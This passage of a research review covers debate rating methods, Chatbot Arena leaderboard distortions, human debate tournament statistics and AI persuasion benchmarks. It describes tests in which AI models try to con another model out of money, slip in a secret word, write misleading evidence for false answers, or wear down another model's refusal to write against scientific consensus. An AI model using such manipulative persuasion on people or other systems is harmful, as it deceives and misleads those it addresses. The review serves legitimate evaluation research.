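Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, whose ratings don't change when exact copies of a player are added. It finds a mixture of players that no other mixture can beat on average, then rates each player by their average lead over that mixture. In the cycle with two copies of C, the mixture is one third A, one third B and one sixth each of the two copies of C, so all four ratings are equal. But a small change in the results can abruptly change which players belong to the mixture. Lanctot and colleagues also criticize the method for being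 highly sensitive to which players take part.

### What happened on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented problems with a pool of opponents come from Chatbot Arena, the LMSYS voting website. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on about two million of its contests, involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

The researchers found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. With that margin, publishing the best of 27 identical copies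 would add about 20 points on average through luck alone.

Real versions differ, so the gain from choosing among them could be larger. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but their figures conflict. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another they report about 50 points from testing 20. The experiment with identical copies is therefore better evidence, though it tested only one pair.

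The site also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while those from the startup Reka peaked at 3.3%. If the results were additive, this imbalance would mainly affect how precise each rating was. Otherwise, it can also change the ratings themselves.

Removing models can have a similar effect when the questions change over time. The share of questions in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When they removed D at the halfway point, the final order of the models changed because D's record no longer included the tasks it did well on. On the real site, 205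 of the 243 models had stopped or nearly stopped appearing in contests without an announcement.

Developers can also train for a particular pool of voters and questions. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. On a test made from the site's questions, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. A debater trained to win before one panel of judges might likewise gain rating points that it would lose before another.

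### Testing whether one number is enough

The simplest test is to compare predicted and observed win rates for each pair. The differences, called *residuals*, should look like random noise. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% of their comparisons, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under additivity, GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The observed rate was 72%, a fairly small error. Larger residuals that follow a pattern would suggest that styles matter. For example, one debater might always do better than expected against opponents who write long arguments.

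Researchers can also count cycles among groups of three, but they have to compare the count with what chance would produce. If a judge decided three matches by tossing coins, a cycle would appear 25% of the time. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found cycles on 4% to 8% of individual instructions, depending on which three models they compared. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23%, close to the rate for coin tosses. Many of these cycles probably reflect an unreliable judge rather than styles that counter one another.

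No three models formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, when results were averaged over all the instructions and each pair of answers was shown in both orders. A few cycles appeared when each pair was shown in a single random order. A rating can therefore work well for whole models even if verdicts on individual questions often conflict.

Hamilton and colleagues propose a single measure of how cyclic a game is. It divides one plus the size of the cyclic part by one plus the size of the transitive part, so a value above 1 means the cyclic part is larger. For the debaters who each win 70%, the value is about 0.57 when A beats C and 3.1 when C beats A. The measure requires results for every pair. In simulations, it took more than 1,000 games per pair to settle, although far fewer gave a good indication.

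Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model by splitting the games in half, fitting ratings to one half, and adding those ratings as extra predictors when modeling the other half. If the model were correct, the extra predictors would improve the fit only by chance. The test rejected the model for chess, tennis, Scrabble and several other games. It did not reject the model for Chatbot Arena, but a second version with different extra predictors did (p = 0.001). This second result is somewhat weaker evidence because they ran that version after the first did not reject the model.

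With about 1.5 million votes, a test can also detect errors too small to matter in practice. Tang and colleagues therefore compared how well different methods predicted each new vote from earlier ones. Their score penalizes confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.693. On Chatbot Arena, Elo scored 0.6607 and a method that tracked every pair separately scored 0.6619. Elo also beat more flexible methods in several games with few results per player, because those methods had too little data to learn from. The flexible methods did better on 27 types of deck in the card game Hearthstone, with thousands of games for each type.

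These studies involve games or single answers, so they do not show how well one number describes debaters who reply to each other. Khan and colleagues' checks on their debate ratings do not settle this either. Their ratings agreed closely with TrueSkill's, but TrueSkill also describes skill with a single number and could miss the same cycle. Their bootstrap intervals assume the formula is correct. The three Claude 2.1 matches used earlier to show why a fit is necessary allow a small test, and they contain a cycle of only about 7 points.

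The 2025 tournament by Carro and colleagues is easier to check for cycles because each of the four models debated all the others. But in the debates where models chose their own positions, a cycle could come from the positions rather than from the models' skill.

When each debater has separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers, additivity needs a different test. A player on the correct side always faces one on the incorrect side, so no three players can all face one another. The smallest test uses four matches, two between different debaters and two in self-play. Suppose A leads B by 270 points when A has the correct answer, and B trails A by 130 when B has it. The correct side's leads are then 270 and −130, which add up to 140. If ratings are additive, the correct side's leads in the two self-play matches must also add up to 140, for example 40 when A debates itself and 100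 when B does. Predictions of judge accuracy from cross-play ratings depend on this additivity. If judges were right only half the time in both self-play matches, those leads would add up to zero, and the cross-play ratings would have overstated the judges' accuracy.

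## What do records of human debating competitions show about persuasive skill?

A rating is useful only if the skill behind it lasts from one debate to the next. Competitive debating is a good place to check this in people because teams meet many opponents and argue both sides, and a judge records every result. *Introducing the Logit Score* (Hanes, 2017) examined 5,313 preliminary rounds among 510 American college teams in the 2014–15 season. The format was policy debate, in which one pair of students (the affirmative) argues for a plan under that year's topic and another pair (the negative) argues against it.

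Hanes ranked the teams by their win percentage over the season and found that the higher-ranked team had won 78% of the time. This is partly circular, because the same wins produced the ranking. An average team debated about 21 rounds, and if coin tosses had decided all of them, the higher-ranked team would still have won roughly 62% of the time. The difference between 62% and 78% reflects skill.

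The results also followed the S-shaped logistic curve used in Elo's formula. Favorites won 64% of rounds when the fitted curve gave them a 55% to 65% chance, 78% when it gave them a 75% to 85% chance, and 96% when it gave them more than a 95% chance.

Good teams still had many bad rounds. Judges score each speaker as well as naming a winner, and in *Testing a New Ranking Method, the Logit Score, with Simulated Tournaments* (2018), Hanes used these scores from a college season to compare the variation between teams with the variation in each team's scores from round to round. Teams' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.54 points, while a single team's score had a standard deviation of 0.67 points across rounds. If the round-to-round variation follows a bell curve, a team whose average is 0.54 points higher than its opponent's will outscore it in only about 72% of rounds. Some of this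 variation must come from judges having different standards, which Hanes did not separate from changes in the teams' performance.

High school debaters differ in strength by a similar amount. Hua (2017), in *The Swiss Tournament Model*, fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to two seasons of American high school policy debate, with about 13,000 rounds in each. The distribution, with many weak teams and a few extremely strong ones, looked much like a lognormal curve. A gap of one standard deviation on that curve is about 174 Elo points, which gives the stronger team a 73% chance of winning. The curve was matched to the data only by eye, so the closeness of this figure to the college one may be partly luck.

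### How many rounds a rating needs

A tournament usually has six to eight preliminary rounds, which is too few to measure a team's skill precisely. Hanes (2018), in *Seven Modest Proposals for Debate Tabulation*, gives the example of a team whose chances of winning its seven rounds are 90%, 80%, 55%, 50%, 45%, 45% and 10%. It should win 3.75 rounds on average but could easily win anywhere from two to six. Hanes estimates that this luck evens out after 30 to 40 rounds. Even so, one college team that won 72% of its 32 rounds had a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 88%, which spans the 72nd to the 99th percentile.

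Hanes therefore considers Elo suitable for a whole season but not for one tournament, and says the same of Glicko, a related system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. A few rounds will hardly change the order if teams enter a tournament with their season ratings, but if all teams start with equal ratings, a few lucky wins can send the wrong ones to the elimination rounds. The 2017 study did not test either system.

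The coaching company DebateDrills has used Elo for two other American school formats: Lincoln–Douglas, with one debater on each side, and Public Forum, with two. *Expanded Methodology and Accuracy of DebateDrills's LD Rankings* (Bovenzi, 2021) gives a K-factor of 80 for the most important Lincoln–Douglas tournaments, twice the highest value used in chess. *In-Depth Exploration of the Methodology and Accuracy of DebateDrills's PF Rankings* (2021) gives a K-factor of 50 for Public Forum. Winners of elimination rounds also receive bonus points, so the ratings partly reward going far in big tournaments.

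Bovenzi checked the forecasts at three tournaments in each format using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a win and the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The debate ratings were about as good as typical sports forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight. They did particularly well in elimination rounds, where teams have longer records and each debate has a panel of judges instead of one.

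### Winning over people who disagreed

Luu, Tan and Smith (2019), in *Measuring Online Debaters’ Persuasive Skill from Text over Time*, came closer to measuring changed minds than tournament verdicts do. They used records from Debate.org, where users debated in writing and other users voted. Because most voters favored the debater they already agreed with, the researchers counted only votes from people who had disagreed with a debater beforehand but still found that debater more convincing. They treated the debater with more of these votes as the winner.

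Such a voter may still have kept their opinion, as most voters on the site did. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), which set 20 experienced debaters against a language model, raters' opinions did tend to move toward the side they had named as the winner.

Luu and colleagues began with 77,595 debates and kept 4,486, all between users who had completed at least five. They tried to predict each winner from the two users' earlier debates, without using the text of the new one. One method used Elo ratings with a K of 32. Another used a profile of each user's past writing, including its length, its emotional words and how often the user hedged. The profile predicted winners at least as well as Elo, even though it contained no wins or losses. Combining the two worked better than Elo alone and nearly as well as a model that analyzed the language of the new debate. Removing Elo from the combination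 reduced its performance by 5.8%, more than removing any other feature.

The way people wrote on Debate.org was one of the things that helped predict who won. One of the more useful predictors was the number of sentences that combined a hedge, such as "it seems that", with words typical of one side of the debate. A debater might use such a sentence to question an opponent's claim without flatly denying it. Winners also wrote more than losers and asked fewer questions, but did not include significantly more links or quotations. None of these features measures whether a claim was true.

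The predictions were poor for newcomers. About half of the combined model's errors came from debates in which at least one user had no earlier record.

Luu and colleagues also concluded that debaters improve with practice. Using each user's final Elo rating, they looked for upsets throughout that user's history. They reasoned that if skill never changed, upsets should be equally common early and late, but they became rarer (p < 0.001). However, Elo gives recent results more weight than old ones, so final ratings would fit the later debates better even if nobody had improved.

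Their other evidence has a similar weakness. The model's 100 highest-rated users wrote longer arguments and used more links over time, while the 100 lowest-rated users showed little improvement. But the model gave the most weight to each user's latest debates, so its highest-rated users would tend to be people whose writing had changed in the direction it rewarded. Practice may well help, but these records are stronger evidence that debaters differ in skill than that they improve.

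### Four teams in one debate

In British Parliamentary debating, the format of the world universities championship, four teams of two compete in each debate. Two teams support the motion and two oppose it, and the judges rank all four. *Introducing Elo Ratings in British Parliamentary Debating*, by Kumar, Goekjian and Coates, proposes treating each ranking as six results, one for every pair of teams. A team's rating is the average of its two speakers' ratings, and both speakers gain or lose the same number of points.

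Suppose speakers rated 2500 and 1500 form a team, rated 2000, that finishes ahead of teams rated 2250, 1900 and 1600. With a K of 32, it gains about 26 points from the first, 11.5 from the second and 3 from the third, so each speaker goes up by about 40. If the team rated 2250 comes second, it loses points overall, because it gains too few from beating the two weaker teams to make up for its loss to the winner.

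The six pairwise results from a four-team debate are less informative than the results of six separate debates. Six separate debates could turn out in 64 ways, but four teams can finish in only 24 orders. If the judges put A above B and B above C, they have also put A above C, so a cycle cannot appear within a debate.

Kumar and colleagues tried the system on the 2014 European championship, with every team starting at 1500. After the preliminary rounds, the ratings agreed fairly well with the official ranking. Sheffield A, which was then tied for twelfth with a rating of 1671, gained 120 points in the elimination rounds and finished first. Cambridge C fell from first to sixth. According to the proposal, one championship is probably too short for ratings to settle.

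Speaker scores may rank teams better than wins do when there are so few rounds. *Summary for Debaters* reports on 337 British Parliamentary tournaments held between 2020 and 2024. In preliminary rounds, each team earns points for its place in every debate, and its speakers receive separate scores. The analysis compared these measures using pairs of teams in elimination debates where one team advanced and the other did not. When the measures disagreed, total speaker scores favored the team that advanced significantly more often than team points did (p = 0.000015). The full paper, *Absolute Metrics and Ranking at Swiss Tournaments*, found the same pattern across tournaments of different lengths, sizes, years and regions.

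The comparison is somewhat unfair to team points. Tournaments choose teams for the elimination rounds mainly by team points, so those teams differ less in points than the whole field does, which makes points less able to predict anything among them. Still, the result agrees with Hanes's simulations of 64-team tournaments. With opponents paired by record, ranking teams by wins placed them an average of 8.4 places from their true rank, while ranking by median speaker score placed them 7.4 places away. Those simulations defined true skill by speaker scores, which gave the scores an advantage.

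Over the 2014–15 college season, average speaker scores matched fewer results than win percentages did. But that test favored win percentages because it checked them against the same rounds used to calculate them. The 337-tournament analysis was fairer because it checked earlier rounds against later ones.

Pairing teams by record, or Swiss pairing, is a further problem because two equally good teams can face very different opposition after one lucky result. Hanes found college teams next to each other in the ranking whose average opponents were 40 percentiles apart. *Punished for Doing Well* simulated British Parliamentary tournaments with unbiased judges and found that ranking by team points still disadvantaged strong teams. According to *Summary for Debaters*, one kind of strong team that deserved a place in the elimination rounds would miss them more than 40% of the time at a tournament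 like the 2024 world championship.

Studies disagree about how much this kind of pairing helps. In Hanes's simulations, it raised the correlation between true rank and rank by wins from 0.74 to 0.82. Hua simulated school tournaments with team strengths taken from real results and found little advantage over random pairing. The difference may be partly because Hua focused mainly on identifying the top teams, while Hanes's correlation covered the whole field.

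### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

In the 2014–15 college season, the affirmative won 52.5% of rounds, equivalent to a lead of about 17 Elo points. On Debate.org, the person who accepted a challenge won nearly 59% of debates, equivalent to a lead of 63 points. Users there suggested that the person accepting benefits from having the last word and being able to choose a weak opponent.

*Topic side bias* (2009), a post on Hanes's blog about debate statistics, measures side bias in college debate by subtracting each team's win rate on the negative from its win rate on the affirmative, then averaging the differences. A simple win rate for each side may partly reflect which teams argued it. Almost every season showed a statistically significant bias, and the favored side depended on the topic. In 2005–06 and 2006–07, less experienced teams did better on the negative, while the most experienced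 did relatively better on the affirmative, so a single correction for side would have been wrong for both groups.

Side bias mostly cancels out of a team's rating if the team argues each side equally often. A judge's political leanings can also cancel out, because they help a team in one round and hurt it in another, but they make each result less reliable. *The "dirty slate"* (Gantt, 2005) found signs of political bias in parliamentary debating, both in tournament results and in a survey.

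Debate results may also reflect bias related to a debater's gender or region. In 35,062 speaker scores from European championships between 2001 and 2013 and the 2013 world championship, Pierson found that men averaged 1.2 points more per round than women. Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* reports that women were about 4 percentage points less likely to win preliminary rounds in American Lincoln–Douglas debate. These gaps could come from biased judges, unequal coaching, or hostility that drives good debaters away. Falkenstien found a more direct sign of bias at the world championship. In early elimination rounds, teams were more likely to advance if the panel included a judge from their own region.

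*Punished for Doing Well* found essentially no bias against second-language speakers in speaker scores after accounting for the bias in team points. But the same judges award both, so the comparison would miss a prejudice that affected both equally. Elo ratings would not reveal such a prejudice either. If judges consistently favor a certain accent, debaters who have it will get higher ratings, and those ratings will correctly predict their wins.

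### Skill without an answer key

Tournament records therefore show that some people win debates much more often than others, whichever side they argue, and that ratings can put debaters in roughly the right order given enough rounds. In the terms used for AI debaters, these are aggregate ratings. They cannot be split into separate ratings for arguing the correct side and the incorrect side, because nobody has marked which side was correct.

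For most motions, nobody can establish which side is right. The American school topic for 2012–13 was whether the federal government should substantially increase its investment in transport infrastructure. Reasonable people can disagree about that after hearing all the evidence, and organizers choose motions on which both sides have good arguments. When the affirmative wins 52.5% of rounds, the record isn't enough to tell whether it wins more often because its case is better, because it can choose the plan, or because the format suits it.

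In each British Parliamentary debate, two of the six pairings are between teams on the same side of the motion, so a third of the results used in the proposed Elo system don't show which position the judges found more convincing.

Apart from the experiments in which people debated questions about short stories, the closest study of human debates with checkable answers is *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2019). It surveyed debaters at two British Parliamentary tournaments, in Munich and Rotterdam, where teams learned their randomly assigned side fifteen minutes before speaking. Each survey included factual statements that would help one side if true. For a motion on breaking up technology companies, one statement was that a 2018 poll found over 60% of Americans wanted more regulation of them. Debaters estimated the probability that each statement was true, and more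 accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning money.

By the time the debate began, debaters were more likely to believe statements that helped their side. They had thought of many more arguments for that side than against it, which accounted for about half of the effect on their beliefs. Hearing the opponents did not bring the two sides' beliefs closer together, although both sides could have moved toward the truth by the same amount.

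The lasting gap is discouraging but weak evidence about judges, because debaters have a reason to resist the other side's arguments, while judges are supposed to weigh both sides. The debate may also not have covered the statements. Schwardmann and colleagues did not ask the judges what they believed, so the study cannot show whether better debaters left judges better informed.

To show this, a study would need questions whose answers the organizers know but the judges don't. Debaters would have to defend correct and incorrect answers equally often, for the 30 or more rounds that a stable rating seems to require. Judges would state how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, both before and after the debate. Researchers could then compare win rates for correct and incorrect answers, as Hanes did for affirmative and negative sides, to see whether the difference grows with experience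 or rating.

People cannot debate copies of themselves, so organizers would also have to match debaters with similar ratings. If judges were right in 60% of debates between weak pairs and 70% of debates between strong pairs, detecting that difference reliably would take about 350 debates of each kind. The college teams in Hanes's study held more than seven times that many rounds in a single season.

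## What do current persuasion benchmarks for AI measure, and do they agree?

The many benchmarks for AI persuasion often rank the same models very differently. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models, and seven different models came first on at least one. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

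The benchmarks differ most in what counts as success. In some, the persuader must win a debate before a judge. In others, it must change another AI model's answer or talk that model into handing over imaginary money. A few measure *opinion shift*, the change in people's stated agreement with a position compared with a control group.

### Winning a debate

*This House Debates AI*, a 2026 study with 20 experienced human debaters, used 100 debates of six turns each. The AI debater was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Five people rated each debate, naming a winner and scoring 11 qualities from 0 to 100. The model won 51.2% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of only 8 Elo points over the average opponent. This percentage is probably based on the 500 individual verdicts, since a share of 100 debates would be a whole number. If the five raters usually agreed, the true win rate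 could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%.

The model ranked 6th of 21 by average score, ahead of 15 of the humans. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. This may be why it ranked so high on average score but won only half the verdicts. The humans averaged just five debates each, and a stable rating seems to require 30 or more.

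*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between two measures of debating. The researchers held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three setups). The researchers then fitted two sets of Bradley–Terry ratings.

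For the first set, online workers read excerpts from two different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs. All nine AI systems ranked above all 13 students. For the second set, a program applied the rules of a formal theory of argument and declared a winner when one side conceded the main claim or withdrew its own. The AI systems ranked much lower on this measure, and the students were competitive with them.

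Robinson and colleagues conclude that the AI systems were more fluent than logically strong. But their formal ratings also depend on how readily a debater concedes. A debater loses at once if it grants the opponent's main claim, however good its arguments were, and can do no worse than draw if it never concedes. Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters often conceded when defending an incorrect answer, so some of these losses may reflect agreeableness instead of poor logic. A weakness of the crowd ratings is that individual workers agreed only slightly, at 0.188 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although each pair of debaters received 42 judgments.

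In the LLM Debate Benchmark, two AI models debate a topic, then swap sides and debate it again, and a panel of three models decides who won. The organizers turn the verdicts into Bradley–Terry ratings. Using models is much cheaper than hiring people, but the ratings measure how well a model persuades AI judges, which may differ from how well it persuades people.

### Persuading another AI model

Most of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared also use an AI model as the audience. One comes from *Persuade Me If You Can*, a benchmark by Bozdag and colleagues. The persuader sends four messages in favor of a contested social or political claim, and the audience model rates its support for the claim from 1 to 5 before and after. The score is the change divided by the largest change possible from the first rating, so a move from 2 to 4 scores two thirds.

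Other tests measure whether the persuader can get another model to take a specific action. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, the persuader plays a con artist who tries to get a donation from a model holding $100. In MakeMeSay, it has to make the other model say a secret word without noticing. In a test that Dementaviciute and colleagues call False Claim, the persuader writes a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer, and the test measures how often the other model then gives that answer.

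One test, Rewrite Text, predicts how people would respond without asking them. The AI model rewrites a text to make it more persuasive, and a program trained on earlier human comparisons estimates how much the text improved.

Dementaviciute and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the audience wherever a test needed one. In three of the original studies, each model had tried to persuade copies of itself, so a model that was hard to persuade could have looked like a poor persuader. With the same audience for every model, a model's own resistance to persuasion doesn't affect its score as a persuader.

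The researchers compared the tests' rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. The average across pairs of tests was 0.25. At that level, two tests agree on which of two models is more persuasive roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This average leaves out one test that gave unreliable results, in which an AI model argues for a wrong answer in a debate with two other models. A limit on message length cut off some arguments. When the researchers removed the limit, most of the order changed, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.21 with the old one.

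Random error probably doesn't explain the disagreement among the other eight tests. Rankings from two halves of each test's items agreed closely, with reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. Correcting for the remaining error raised the average agreement between tests only from 0.25 to 0.29.

Much of the agreement between tests came from small models, which most tests placed near the bottom. Average agreement was 0.35 among the ten smaller models but 0.00 among the five most capable ones. Five models is a small sample, but safety rules mainly concern these models. Which of the five a regulator would find most persuasive depends largely on the test used.

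### Unable to persuade, or unwilling

Some models rank low because they refuse the task, and Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay. When the researchers left out refusals and empty replies, average agreement between the tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

Models can also decline to argue for a false answer without saying so. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused the False Claim test, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false answer instead of supporting it. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the false answer, the model succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. It may have supported only the false answers that were easiest to believe, so 91% could overstate its ability. Still, its low original score was poor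 evidence that it could not mislead.

When only those paragraphs were counted, the average correlation between False Claim and the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. Both versions of the score are useful, because the original measures what a released model does when someone asks it to mislead, while the second is closer to measuring what it could do if someone removed its safeguards.

General ability also influences the rankings. Dementaviciute and colleagues tested all fifteen models on knowledge and reasoning and on following instructions. The ranking from *Persuade Me If You Can* had a correlation of 0.90 with the combined score, higher than with any other persuasion test. A benchmark that nearly reproduces a general ranking adds little information, even though capable models may well be better persuaders. Once the researchers removed the effect of general ability from all eight rankings,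 average agreement fell to 0.15.

Agreement among the five tests that involve open argument or a harmless request was 0.56, compared with 0.03 among the three that involve deception. Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the first five tests and in the bottom two on all three deception tests. But the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping just eight tests, and after correction for this, the split could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

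Even the choice of simulated listener can change how models rank. In a test where models encourage someone to eat less meat, one simulated listener was easy to persuade and another was hard. The model rankings for the two listeners had a correlation of −0.30, so models that did well with one tended to do slightly worse with the other.

### Changing people's opinions

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Some participants talked with a chatbot, usually for about seven turns, about either a $15 federal minimum wage or in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Others saw a placebo, such as an unrelated video. The main result is how much the chatbot increased the share of people on its side, compared with the placebo.

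In the August 2025 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both issues, 22.4 percentage points on tuition and 15.9 on the minimum wage. The smallest effects were 18.8 points for Grok 4 on tuition and 11.7 for GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage. A second experiment in November 2025 tested newer models, which argued against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8.

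Some of the gaps in this ranking are small, although Chen and colleagues describe it as stable. On the minimum wage in November, Claude led GPT-5 by 2.2 points, which chance could easily produce. Its 6-point lead over Grok was about three times the standard error, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

The order also depended on the instructions. Half of the chatbots received a plain request to persuade, and the other half received an *information prompt* that told them to rely on facts and evidence. The effects in November, in percentage points, were:

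| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. Claude's overall lead depends on averaging the two prompts, because GPT-5 and Claude were practically tied when each used its better prompt. The estimates have standard errors of 2.3 to 5.4 points, so the exact order is uncertain. But GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in August, from 17.1 points with the plain prompt to 12.7 with the information prompt, where it also came last.

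The side a chatbot argued made a larger difference than the choice of model. Grok 4, the weakest persuader overall, moved people by 16.9 points when it argued for the two policies, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by only 11.8 points when it argued against the policies. The two groups of participants started with different views, so one may have been easier to persuade. Either way, testing each model on both sides is as important in opinion benchmarks as it is in debates.

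*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also describes a Claude model, Opus 4.6, as consistently the best of the six AI models it used. Participants rated their agreement with British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, and a control group chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical. However, the researchers gave every model an information prompt in the opinion experiments. This kind of prompt helped Claude and hurt OpenAI's models in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, so it may account for part of Claude's lead here too.

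Most opinion benchmarks ask for people's views right after the conversation, when the effect is probably largest. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

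The researchers also measured how much people donated. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

### Are the best debaters also the best at changing minds?

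The AI results are not yet enough to answer this, because the debates and the opinion experiments described here have no model version in common. The nearest match is GPT-4o, which Robinson and colleagues used as a debater and Hackenburg and colleagues used, in its ChatGPT version, as a persuader. Comparing two rankings requires more than one model. Dementaviciute and colleagues also excluded tournaments from their comparison, because a tournament result depends on which other models take part.

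There is better evidence about people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 56 elite debaters, each a semifinalist or better at a major international competition. They also ran a persuasion tournament among 1,154 ordinary online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to take part in the main experiment. The results there, compared with the control group, were:

| Persuader | Opinion shift, in points |
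|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI models | 12.9 |

The elite debaters did clearly better than random workers, but they were only 1.1 points ahead of the tournament winners, within the margin of error. The debaters had also helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The tournament winners had no paid research time, although they had held more practice conversations. So years of competitive debating gave at most a small advantage over people selected directly for changing minds.

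The researchers found no measurable differences in persuasiveness among the elite debaters. In college debate, by contrast, stronger teams beat weaker ones often enough to produce a useful ranking. But everyone in this group was an exceptional debater, and each held only about 18 conversations. A study that included average and poor debaters might find a closer relation between winning debates and changing minds.

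Limits on message length and speed may affect AI persuaders more than human ones. The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a second experiment, the researchers coached the debaters and restricted some of the AI conversations to roughly human length and speed. The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, and an unrestricted AI did about 4 points better than either. Debates usually limit the length of each turn, so a model that succeeds in conversation by writing more could lose much of its advantage in a debate.

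### Benchmarks with a right answer

Most of these benchmarks do not show whether the persuader was right, and neither do the records of human debating competitions. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of individual claims, but an accurate claim can support a mistaken conclusion.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries to distinguish beneficial from harmful influence on contested questions, using public deliberation as its standard. Its main result is how well a model's influence correlates with that standard, rather than how far the model moves people. In Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the researchers say that they are not aiming for a perfect correlation, but that a correlation of zero or below would concern them. The benchmark is useful for detecting a model that pulls people in strange directions. But people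 can deliberate carefully and still reach a false conclusion, so a good result would not show that a model leads them to the truth.

The researchers also plan to test new models on simulated users and to run an experiment with people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. They will need to choose the simulated users carefully, because in the test about eating less meat, the ranking of models changed depending on which simulated user was listening.

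A few benchmarks use questions with an accepted answer, including False Claim, the debate test that Dementaviciute and colleagues found unreliable, and the test in Maritaca AI's *Persuasion by artificial intelligence*. In the Maritaca AI test, one AI model tries to talk another into writing an essay against scientific consensus. The second model would refuse a single direct request for such an essay, but it often gives in over a longer conversation. Maritaca AI reports that the stronger model wins.

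In all three, however, the persuader always argues for the wrong answer, so these tests can provide something like an incorrect rating, but not a correct rating or a correct-side advantage. Suppose a debater defends true and false answers equally often, and wins 60% of its contests when defending a false one. If it wins 80% when defending a true one, the judge is right in 60% of all contests. If it wins only 50%, the judge is right in 45%, which is worse than guessing. A benchmark that tests only false answers would give the debater the same score in both cases.

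## Did more persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth in the reading-comprehension experiments?

In the largest of these experiments, an AI judge that had not read the story chose the correct answer more often as AI debaters became better at winning. When a lone adviser became better at winning, however, the judge chose the correct answer less often. These persuaders defended true and false answers equally often, so the results show whether persuasive skill raised or lowered the judge's accuracy, which a benchmark that uses only false answers does not measure.

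The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, some people had unlimited time to read the text and others had only 45 seconds. Debate researchers mostly use the hard questions, which the untimed readers answered correctly and most of the timed readers did not. They keep two of the four answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

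### Early debates that did not help

The first attempts on these questions failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the texts and argue for correct or incorrect answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the text. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

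The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question and could look through the text. They were least accurate with the text alone and most accurate when they also had the excerpts. Adding the arguments to the excerpts did not clearly help.

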